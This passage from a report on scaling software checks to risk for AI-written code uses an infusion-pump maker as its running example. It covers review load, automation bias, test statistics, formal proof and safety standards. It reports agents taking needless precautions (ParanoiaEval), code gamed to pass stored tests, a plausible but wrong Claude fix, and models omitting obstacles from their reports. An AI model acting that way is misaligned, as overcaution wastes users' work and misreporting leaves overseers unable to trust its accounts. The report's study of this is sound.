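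A limit on the pump's rate might not help either, since the same rate would be correct for a much heavier patient. A better third check would use different information. The firm could compare the weight with the patient's hospital record, or have nurses in a trial weigh people on the ward's scales and enter the result. Either would probably reduce the risk more than another reader of the same specification would.

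### Multiplying the factors or using the worst one

Many teams rate risks on a scale without estimating a probability or a cost in dollars, and they then have to combine the ratings. FMEA traditionally multiplies them, and another approach is to use only the worst one. The table applies both methods to the pump maker's four jobs, using invented ratings from 1 to 10. A high rating for "hard to detect" means an error would probably go unnoticed.

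| Job | Impact | Probability | Hard to detect | Product | Worst rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log script | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Dashboard prototype | 1 | 7 | 4 | 28 | 7 |
| Dose converter | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Alarm design | 10 | 7 | 8 | 560 | 10 |

Multiplying the ratings ranks the throwaway dashboard above the dose converter, partly because the ratings don't measure how much worse one error is than another. A patient's death is far more than ten times as bad as a wasted minute, but the scale can only give it a 10. Multiplication also lets a good score on one factor offset a terrible score on another, which a cap is meant to prevent.

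Ralf Müller's *Vibe-Coding Risk Radar* uses the worst of five factors instead: the type of code, the safety of the programming language, where the code will run, how sensitive its data is, and how far a failure could spread. It rates AI-written code on each, and the highest rating decides which of four tiers the code falls into. Müller took this rule from the safety standard IEC 61508, where the highest applicable level governs. Code in the lowest tier needs only automated checks. The second tier adds AI review and integration tests, and the third requires a human reviewer, an analysis of possible attacks and an attempt to break in. In the top tier, the team severely restricts the use of AI and has someone independent verify the result.

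A later post, *Your chatbot can run rm -rf. Your linter has no idea*, extends the rule to software with a language model inside it. The command in the title deletes files without asking for confirmation. If the model can call other tools, the software belongs in at least the third tier, and if the model can run code by itself in a loop, the software belongs in the fourth. This holds even if the rest of the application is only a dashboard. The rule is a sensible way to account for what the software does.

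The worst-factor rule prevents low scores on other factors from hiding a potential disaster, but it discards a lot of information. It gives the dose converter and the alarm design the same rating, although the firm can check the converter far more thoroughly. None of the Radar's five dimensions measures how easily someone could detect an error, so the Radar would presumably put both jobs in the top tier and severely restrict AI for each. The firm would do better to spend its effort on strong, independent checks of the converter, whether a person or AI writes the code. When applied to all three ratings in the table, the rule also overstates the risk of the dashboard, which scores 7 only because early versions will probably be wrong.

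*Assay* (2026), a design for tracking evidence about AI-written code, mixes the two approaches. It scores each module of a program by averaging measures of how often people have changed it recently and how many other modules depend on it. To decide which checks a change requires, it combines the highest score among the modules the change could affect with how far the change spreads. Small, low-risk changes need only tests, while those at the highest level need a person's approval.

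The highest score is only as reliable as the scores it is chosen from. *Assay* uses the number of dependent modules as a rough measure of the cost of an error, with ten or more giving the maximum. If the dose converter has changed only once in recent months and only one other module uses it, its score would be 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, among the lowest in the pump. *Assay* claims only that its rules are explicit, take little work to apply, and never reduce the scrutiny required when risk or spread increases. Those properties are useful, but counting connections between modules cannot show that a module controls a drug.

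The pump maker should first consider impact alone. If an error could injure someone, a cap applies, and a low probability can help the firm meet that cap but doesn't exempt the firm from it. For other errors, the firm can multiply impact by probability, preferably using rough dollar estimates, because they at least reflect the difference between a wasted minute and a lost day.

### The cost of too much caution

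A firm can also check too much. If the pump maker had engineers read 1,000 log scripts at $10 each, it would spend $10,000 to avoid about $800 of wasted time. The greater harm could be to safety, because the same engineers also have to review the dose converter. At Meta, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling as AI increased the amount of code. Time spent on trivial changes could therefore delay the review of dangerous ones.

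Agents also take unnecessary precautions. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParanoiaEval*, built 200 pairs of programming tasks that were identical except for one fact, which made a precaution unnecessary in one version. For example, an agent has no reason to back up data if the project shows that the data can be regenerated. Eight models attempted every task three times, using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

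Even with the fact available, the models took the unnecessary precaution in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model. More capable models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 5 completed the most tasks of the four Claude models but also had the highest rate of unnecessary precautions. Automated tests rarely exposed the problem, since 92.7% of the runs with an unnecessary precaution still passed.

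Twenty experienced developers then rated 800 successful runs without knowing which model had produced them. They would have accepted the result as it stood in 38% of the runs with unnecessary precautions, compared with 78% of the others. Their satisfaction was also 1.27 points lower, on a five-point scale, for the runs with unnecessary precautions. The ratings don't show how much time or money the extra work would take. An agent can also have a low rate of needless precautions because it is careless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate mainly because it seldom took the precautions being measured, even when nothing had ruled them out.

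Clear limits greatly reduced excess checking. When the instructions stated how much checking to do, such as how many times to repeat a test, models exceeded that amount in 26.4% of runs, compared with 78.5% when no limit was given. Luo and colleagues connect this to an old observation in risk management that efforts to reduce a risk have no natural stopping point. The checking formula can provide one, because the value of each further check falls as fewer errors remain. But agents barely responded to evidence that someone else was already responsible for a check. Their rate of needless precautions was 21.8% without that evidence and 20.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

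People don't always match their caution to the risk. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they were to accept eight kinds of code change without further explanation, if a person had written the change and if an AI had. All the changes had passed automated tests. For every kind, more respondents were less willing to accept the AI's change than were more willing. Willingness dropped most for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Some extra caution is reasonable if a team's AI makes more mistakes than its people, and a refactoring can go wrong. But if reviewers ask for more explanation mainly because an AI wrote the code, they may spend that effort on changes where an error would do little harm.

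## Can review, testing or proof replace trust in the author?

There is a strong case that good enough checks make the author irrelevant. If a check catches every error, a careless author's work is as safe to use as a careful one's. A pump runs the same instructions whoever wrote them, and people accept the factors of RSA-896 because they can multiply them, whatever they think of Claude. If the author is irrelevant, reviewers who are harder on AI's code than on a colleague's would be wasting their effort.

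The author still matters when a check misses some errors. Even if review catches 90% of errors, an author who makes ten times as many mistakes leaves ten times as many in the product. Whether checks can replace trust in the author therefore depends on how close they come to catching everything in practice.

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from a software security firm, argues that a language model doesn't guarantee to preserve the meaning of source code, which is a compiler's job when it turns that code into instructions for a processor. This matters because some programmers compare AI to a compiler and suggest that people may not need to read its code, since hardly anyone reads a compiler's output. In the essay's test, three leading models translated a one-line function from the language C into Python. All three translations behave differently from the original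 when the number gets too large, because C leaves the result undefined while Python produces a bigger number. Without a guarantee from the tool, any assurance has to come from checking each result.

### When reviewers can't keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval). By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The main estimate is that AI raised output by about half, and wider changes at the company may explain the rest of the increase.

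The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, even though by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. That seems to support the view that the author doesn't matter, although the checks had also changed. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
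|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before.

Reversals may not have become more common because AI review successfully replaced human review, or because human reviewers never caught many of the errors that lead to a reversal. Quality may also have fallen in ways that reversals don't measure. For example, if software calculates a wrong dose and nobody notices, nobody will undo the change that caused it. He et al. regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some harm.

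The share of reversals can also fall while their number rises. According to the study's model, reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. If each faulty change does as much harm as before, the total damage can increase even though the error rate is lower.

Open-source projects show similar gaps in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI probably account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit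 review. Among these, contributors who didn't own any of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members, the opposite of what one would expect from a careful project.

### Looking at an error without seeing it

Automation bias can make code review less effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool didn't flag. At the pump maker, an engineer might commit the first kind of error by accepting an AI's false assurance that a rounding rule is safe. An engineer who skips the code that handles a patient's weight because an AI reviewer had no comments on it risks an error of omission.

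Wrong suggestions from an AI can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being shown suggested ratings they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 80% when it was right. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

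Those percentages don't carry over to code review, because the experimenters supplied the suggestions, which were wrong more often than those of any tool people would choose to use. But the experiment shows that an expert who would have spotted a mistake working alone may miss it after seeing a confident wrong answer.

The safety report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Correcting a design flaw in a large change usually takes far more work than approving the change, so reviewers may be most tempted to let through the errors that are hardest to fix.

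Programmers who use AI to write code can also become overconfident in it. An early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. The 33 who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than the others, but were more likely to believe that it was secure. The model they used is long obsolete, so the study is a poor guide to how secure AI-written code is now, but programmers may still be overconfident in it.

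More recent evidence suggests that people understand their code less well when they produce it with AI. In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026), 69 people, mostly students, worked on one programming task with AI and another without it, with up to 75 minutes for each. They then answered questions about the code they had just produced. Their median completion score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it, but their median score on the questions was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. After adjusting for differences such as task and experience, the study estimated that using AI lowered question scores by about six percentage points.

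That loss is modest, and may be partly because the participants had more finished code to explain. The largest drop came when master's students wrote a set of tests from scratch. They averaged 93% on the questions without AI and 55% with it, but only about a dozen students did this task, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A similar drop among programmers more widely would be a serious problem, because people who don't understand their own tests can't say what passing them proves.

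A firm can reduce automation bias by changing the order of work. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, although they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. At the pump maker, an engineer could calculate a few awkward doses by hand, and list what might go wrong, before opening the AI's code or its summary. Common practice seems to be to consult the AI first. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review. An AI summary may well help a reviewer find the riskiest lines, but it also makes the human review less independent of the AI.

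### How much can an AI reviewer catch?

AI reviewers don't get tired, and they are improving quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. They asked AI agents to review each change without telling them it contained a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. The best result rose to that level from 47.7% between February and July 2026.

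The best agent found 64.2% of the bugs that the projects' original reviewers had missed, which is good evidence that AI review can add to human review. But the agent still missed more than a quarter of all the bugs in the benchmark. The benchmark also includes only bugs that someone eventually found, so it can't show how well agents detect bugs that no one has found yet.

The agents' performance also fell by as much as 25.5% on another 800 changes from private codebases at a large company, partly because more of the bugs there depended on knowledge from outside the change. Agents did worse on large changes and on bugs involving distant parts of the code. Even the best agent ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps, and some accepted misleading descriptions of what a change did. These weaknesses therefore resemble those of human reviewers and are greatest where a task is least closed.

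Giving human reviewers an AI-written review doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of severe ones, and saved them no time. The AI's comments had redirected the developers' attention.

### What a clean test record proves

A test doesn't depend on anyone's attention, and a computer can repeat it millions of times. Suppose that every run of a program has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. As Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain, the chance of getting through n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

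(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a program completes n test runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred clean runs therefore support the claim that the program fails less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, a program would survive 300 runs only about 5% of the time.

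The pharmacist's hundred correct answers, treated purely as a random sample, rule out only failure rates above 3%. The pump maker would need three million infusions without a dangerous error to show that the rate is no more than one per million.

The testing time needed becomes impractical for the most dangerous systems. Showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 342,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives that rate as the limit for catastrophic failures of critical systems on civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

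Butler and Finelli considered a stricter limit, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would run an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of about 114 years to see the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program. After the program has run for t hours without a failure, that observer should expect only an even chance that it will run for another t hours without one. A thousand hours without a failure are therefore very little evidence that the program will run without failing for the next million.

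Fixing bugs as they appear leaves the rare ones in place, because the most frequent bugs appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program can contain many such faults and still pass every test anyone has time to run.

Software that a computer can test much faster than people use it is an important exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day, and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, but the dose converter might. Its answer depends only on the numbers entered, and a computer could compare a million results a second with a separate calculation. At that rate, testing three billion conversions would take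 50 minutes.

That would be strong evidence if the separate calculation is right and the test inputs resemble the real ones. Testing a billion weights in kilograms doesn't show what happens when a nurse enters pounds. The alarm system can't be checked this way, because its behaviour depends on long sequences of events and someone has to judge whether each response was right.

### When the code or the model changes

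Evidence from testing applies to the version the firm tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, which may be far worse, and that only a long period of running without failures after the fix can show that it hasn't. If an agent edits the dose converter, the firm can repeat its 50-minute test, but if the agent edits alarm software that has run in hospitals for five years, much of the evidence from those years may no longer apply.

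An update to the AI model itself doesn't invalidate the tests of code the old model wrote, because that code hasn't changed. But the firm loses its evidence about how reliable the tool is. Suppose an agent has written 300 small functions and the firm has found no serious fault in any of them. If the firm's checks are reliable, the rule of three puts the agent's rate of serious faults below 1%. That estimate applies only to the old model. The new model will probably make fewer mistakes, but they may be of different kinds.

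Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about development methods with a good track record. Past success supports a new product only if that product is similar to the earlier ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar software products are. Even if they were perfectly similar, the record would have to be long. For someone who starts with no opinion, n successes in n attempts imply a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt succeeds, which is only 98% after 50 successes. A firm that writes ten such functions a week and gets a new model every three months would have about 130 results from each model. From those results alone, the firm could not show a fault rate below about 2.3%.

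Running more tests also can't correct a mistake in the expected answers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model misreads the specification in the same way when writing both the code and the tests. The chance of an undetected fault is then at least about 1%, however many tests the firm runs.

Comparing two separately written programs helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs, and Butler and Finelli showed that this is hard to establish. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. They might actually fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, and a century of testing would still probably reveal no joint failure.

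### Passing the test but missing its purpose

The rule of three also assumes that the author didn't shape the code around the tests. An agent that can read the pharmacist's hundred answers could write a converter that passes every test by looking up those cases in a stored list, but gets everything else wrong. The firm can prevent this by hiding some of the tests, generating new random inputs and denying the agent permission to edit the test files. An engineer who reads the code would also notice the list at once. For a short function, reading and testing together are much stronger than either alone.

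An agent can miss the purpose of a check without deliberately exploiting it. The Trail of Bits essay gives an example from Vendetect, its author's tool for detecting copied code. After a user found that Vendetect crashed, Claude blamed a function that calls itself, rewrote it, and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The author found the explanation plausible, and the crash was gone, but Vendetect now produced no output and failed its existing tests. The crash had actually been caused by two files whose names differed only in capitalization, on a computer that treats such names as identical.

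Anyone who checked only for the crash would have accepted the change. METR's maintainers also saw changes that passed automated tests without fixing the reported fault.

The agent's own account of its work can't fill these gaps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. At the pump maker, an agent that couldn't open the file of test weights might still report that the converter was ready. The firm should get the test results, including the number of tests run, from the system that ran them rather than from the agent's summary.

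### A proof that doesn't depend on its author

Testing checks a program on only some inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. The pump maker would first write the requirement as a mathematical statement, such as "for every dose, weight and concentration in the permitted range, the converter's output is within 0.05 mL/h of the formula's value". A person or an AI then writes a proof, in very small steps, that the code satisfies the statement. A program called a proof checker compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

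Once a statement about the code has been proved, the author's reliability no longer matters for that statement. An AI could produce a thousand faulty proofs before a correct one, and the failures would only use up computing time. Proof therefore comes closest to a check that catches every error, but it only catches errors that contradict the statement.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no efficient method exists. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. An unfamiliar construction is hard for a human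 referee to check, but Lean applies the same rules to every proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

People still have to trust Lean, and they have to confirm that the statement it checked is the conjecture and that the proof adds no assumptions. This takes much less work than checking the proof. The conjecture is also an unusually favourable case, because experts had agreed on what it meant long before anyone proved it.

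Software can benefit in the same way. A proof about timing covers every possible order of events, so it can rule out a fault that appears once in a million runs as easily as one that appears every time. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of proving that a protocol can never deadlock. They worried that proofs might contain errors but expected better techniques to greatly reduce that problem, and proof checkers have done so. In 1993 they thought proof might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of none that yet qualified. The arithmetic of a dose converter is now a good candidate.

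Proof has traditionally required scarce expertise, and AI could make it much easier. Burns and colleagues warn that AI is producing code faster than people can audit it, and recommend developing models that generate code together with a formal proof. The Trail of Bits essay similarly calls for tools that can prove that an AI's change preserves a program's intended behaviour. Both treat this as future work. A model that can prove a famous conjecture can presumably prove many facts about small programs, but a commercial product relies on libraries and hardware that may have no formal description. It also changes often, so engineers may have to repair the proof with every release.

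### A proof is only as good as its specification

A correct proof can establish a useless property. Suppose the pump maker asks for a verified version of its log-sorting script and specifies only that the output must list files in date order. A script that always returns an empty list satisfies that requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification also has to say that the output contains exactly the same files as the input. That omission is easy to spot in a sorting script, but a specification for a whole infusion pump could have many that are harder to spot.

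The proof of the dose converter, like the pharmacist's answers, would assume that the weight is in kilograms. The firm could make the software treat kilograms and pounds as separate types of data, so that it rejects any calculation that mixes them. Within the program, this would prevent the kind of error that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter, but it wouldn't stop a nurse from typing a weight in pounds, such as 154, into a box marked "kg".

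A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and Littlewood and Strigini regarded the possibility that this description is wrong as the more fundamental problem. Engineers on Ariane 4 could have proved that the guidance software's conversion would never overflow as long as horizontal velocity stayed below a certain limit. The proof would have been valid, but Ariane 5 would still have exceeded the limit. However, the engineers would have had to write the limit down, and someone might then have compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory.

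Proof can help in a similar way with the pump's alarms. Suppose engineers try to prove that an alarm always sounds within one second of the motor stopping unexpectedly. With the two modules described earlier, the attempt would fail because silencing one alarm holds back the next, and the engineers would find the conflict before any patient was at risk. But someone would first have to think of the property, and no proof can show that one second is soon enough.

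Burns and colleagues expect engineers to face this kind of problem more often as AI writes more of the code. They argue that the main question changes from whether a system meets its specification to whether the specification describes the right system. With a checked proof, the pump maker can stop worrying about who wrote the dose converter, but it has to be much more careful about who wrote the specification. If an agent also drafted the specification, a pharmacist and a nurse should read it before anyone relies on the proof.

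## How do safety standards match rigour to consequences, and where do AI tools fit?

Regulators and customers expect companies that make aircraft, cars or medical devices to follow a safety standard, which sets how thoroughly to check software according to the harm a failure could do. The main standards are DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62304 for medical devices. All three appeared before AI coding agents, but DO-178C and ISO 26262 have detailed rules on when a company may rely on a software tool without checking its output, and those rules apply to AI tools too.

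### Aviation: levels A to E

Engineers assign a system's software a level based on what would happen to the aircraft if the system failed. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, which usually means losing the aircraft. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists the objectives the developer has to meet at each level, such as showing that the tests cover every requirement.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
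|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount, but tests must cover every requirement |
| E | None | 0 | None |

The biggest jump is between D and C. Level A has only two more objectives than B, but its testing is much more demanding. The infusion pump's alarm shows the difference, although DO-178C doesn't apply to pumps. Suppose the program sounds an alarm if there is air in the line or the battery is low, unless a nurse has silenced an alarm in the past two minutes. A single test in which the alarm sounds could run every statement. Level B would add a test in which it stays silent. Level A would need at least four tests:

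| Air in line | Battery low | Recently silenced | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Silent |
| Yes | No | No | Alarm |
| No | Yes | No | Alarm |
| Yes | No | Yes | Silent |

The last test is the dangerous case described earlier, in which a nurse silences a battery warning and air then enters the line. The program passes because its requirements specify that it stay silent. Even the strictest coverage rule in DO-178C therefore can't reveal a wrong requirement.

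The standard deals with requirements in other ways, including reviews and traceability. Developers must be able to trace each system requirement down through more detailed requirements to the source code, and trace each piece of code back up. Code that nobody asked for then stands out because it doesn't trace back to any requirement.

None of this measures how often the software will fail. Rapita Systems lists a target of one failure in a billion for catastrophic conditions, but no practical amount of testing could demonstrate such a rate. DO-178C instead requires disciplined work, on the assumption that it produces reliable software. In support, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. The two 737 MAX crashes don't count as software failures in this record because the aircraft's software largely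 met its specification. The record is therefore good evidence that the standard leads to correct code, but weaker evidence that it leads to the right requirements.

### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 rates each hazard on three scales. Severity (1 to 3) is how badly it could injure someone. Exposure (1 to 4) is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability (1 to 3) is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. Together, the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

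The standard lists the combinations in a table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Steering that locks at motorway speed might score 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which makes it ASIL D. If the steering could lock only in a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year, the exposure rating would fall to 1 and the level to A. A failure that could kill someone can therefore get the lowest integrity level. The controllability rating also depends on a prediction of how people will react, much like Boeing's assumption about pilots on the 737 MAX.

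Even simple software can be assigned the top safety level, ASIL D. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that Amazon Web Services built with the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. One of the paper's example functions, labelled ASIL D, checks that the engine is turning at between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, which takes little more than two comparisons.

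### Medical devices: classifying the pump

IEC 62304 puts software in class A if a failure couldn't lead to an unacceptable risk, in class B if a failure could cause a non-serious injury, and in class C if a failure could cause death or serious injury. Engineers have to assume the software will fail, so they can't justify a lower class by saying a fault is unlikely. They can, however, take account of protection outside the software, such as a hardware interlock.

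The pump maker's dose converter is in class C because an overdose could kill a patient. A mechanical limit on the flow doesn't justify a lower class, because a rate that is right for a heavy patient can be an overdose for a lighter one. The alarm software is also in class C.

A small module that counts operating hours for service engineers could be in class A, but only if the company can show that it can't interfere with anything more important, for example because it runs on a separate processor. Otherwise it takes the class of the whole pump. The log script and the dashboard prototype aren't part of the device, so the standard doesn't cover them. It would cover the dashboard if a hospital used it to find out when a pump had stopped.

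Developers have to write requirements and test the complete system in every class. Class B adds a documented architecture, checks on individual code units and tests of how the units work together. Class C adds a detailed design for every unit and extra checks on areas such as boundary values, memory use and fault handling.

The detailed design has to be precise enough for someone to implement the unit correctly. For its higher levels, DO-178C similarly calls for requirements so detailed that a programmer can write the code without further information. The standards therefore make dangerous tasks more closed before anyone writes the code, as well as adding checks afterwards. An AI given a good class C design has a fairly easy job, because most of the open-ended work was done during design.

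The classes don't reflect how easy the result is to check, though, so the dose converter and the alarm software are both in class C.

### When a tool needs qualifying

Tool qualification is the evidence that a standard demands before a company may rely on a tool's output without checking it. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualifying if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies the output. A text editor needs no qualification because it doesn't replace any required step. A code generator does replace one, but it needs no qualification if engineers review and test its code as they would a colleague's. If they intend to skip that work, they have to qualify the tool under a companion standard, DO-330, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains.

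*AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, lists five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool's level depends on the software and on what an error in the tool could do.

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
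| Miss a fault, when the company also uses the result to cut back another step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* describes how a company classifies a software tool under ISO 26262. The company first asks whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the product or leave one undetected. If so, it estimates how likely someone is to catch the tool's error. A high chance puts the tool at tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), a medium chance at TCL2 and anything else at TCL3. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools*, only TCL2 and TCL3 tools must go through qualification.

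The name "confidence level" is misleading. Validas points out that TCL1 means only that the company must check the tool's output, not that the tool is good. Validas adds that this checking can cost more than qualifying the tool. That may well be true for a stable tool, but Validas sells qualification services and so has an interest in the comparison.

IEC 62304 has no comparable set of tool levels. Medical companies usually rely on the quality management standard ISO 13485, which requires them to validate the software they use in their own processes in proportion to the risk.

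### An AI writer, tester and reviewer

Suppose an AI writes AUMOVIO's engine-speed function and sets the upper limit to 600 instead of 6,000. That error could reach the car, so the tool has an impact. But engineers compare the code with the requirement and test the values 799, 800, 6,000 and 6,001. These checks would almost certainly expose the error, so the AI is at TCL1 and needs no qualification, even though the function is ASIL D. If the engineers stopped checking, the AI would move to TCL3. An unchecked AI that wrote Level A aviation software would need TQL-1.

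An AI that writes only the tests can't put a fault into the car, but its tests can fail to detect one. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives the example of an AI-written test for a temperature conversion. The test gets its expected answer by calling the same function it is supposed to check, so it can never fail. It may still run every line and get a perfect coverage score. An engineer who reads the test should notice the problem. The company could also plant faults on purpose, such as the 600, and see whether any test fails. The AI needs no qualification if the company uses checks like these. Otherwise, it would be at TCL3, or usually at TQL-5 in aviation.

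An AI reviewer is harder to check, because a review with no comments looks the same whether the code is right or the reviewer has missed something. If the company keeps its own full review and adds the AI's comments, the AI needs no qualification. If the AI's approval replaces the engineers' review, and later tests wouldn't reliably catch what it misses, the AI is at TCL3. In aviation it would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 at Levels A and B if the company also used its approval to cut back another step, such as testing.

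Some invented figures show why an unchecked reviewer can need more evidence than a checked writer. Suppose an AI gets one function in 100 dangerously wrong, and the engineers' checks together miss one such fault in 1,000. The chance that a dangerous function gets through is

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

The company doesn't need a long record of the writer's work, since even a 5% error rate would leave a risk of only one in 20,000. If an AI reviewer replaced all the checks, the company would have to show that the reviewer misses no more than one fault in 1,000 to keep the risk at one in 100,000. By the rule of three, the reviewer would have to catch about 3,000 realistic faults in a row. The best AI reviewer in the benchmark described earlier missed 28% of bugs, which would put the risk at about one in 360.

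If their output goes unchecked, ISO 26262 can put a tool that writes code and a tool that reviews it at the same level, TCL3. DO-178C demands far more of the writing tool, presumably because a reviewer's mistake does harm only if the code already contains an error. That is sensible if the writer and reviewer rarely go wrong on the same code. But Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites research by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. Among the larger, more accurate models, errors were highly correlated even between models from different companies. This makes DO-178C's lighter treatment of reviewing tools much harder to justify when AI both writes and reviews the code.

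### Why language models are hard to qualify

In September 2025, Seres, whose company Astra Labs sells AI tools for safety-critical development, considered it not yet feasible to qualify a language model under DO-330. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a program that checks code mathematically, qualification requires a document that specifies how the tool should behave and where its limits are, a plan for verifying that behaviour, a process for reporting and resolving problems, and strict control over which version people use.

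The first of these documents is a major obstacle. The definition of a programming language largely settles what a correct result is for a compiler, but nobody has a similar definition for a tool that accepts any request in English.

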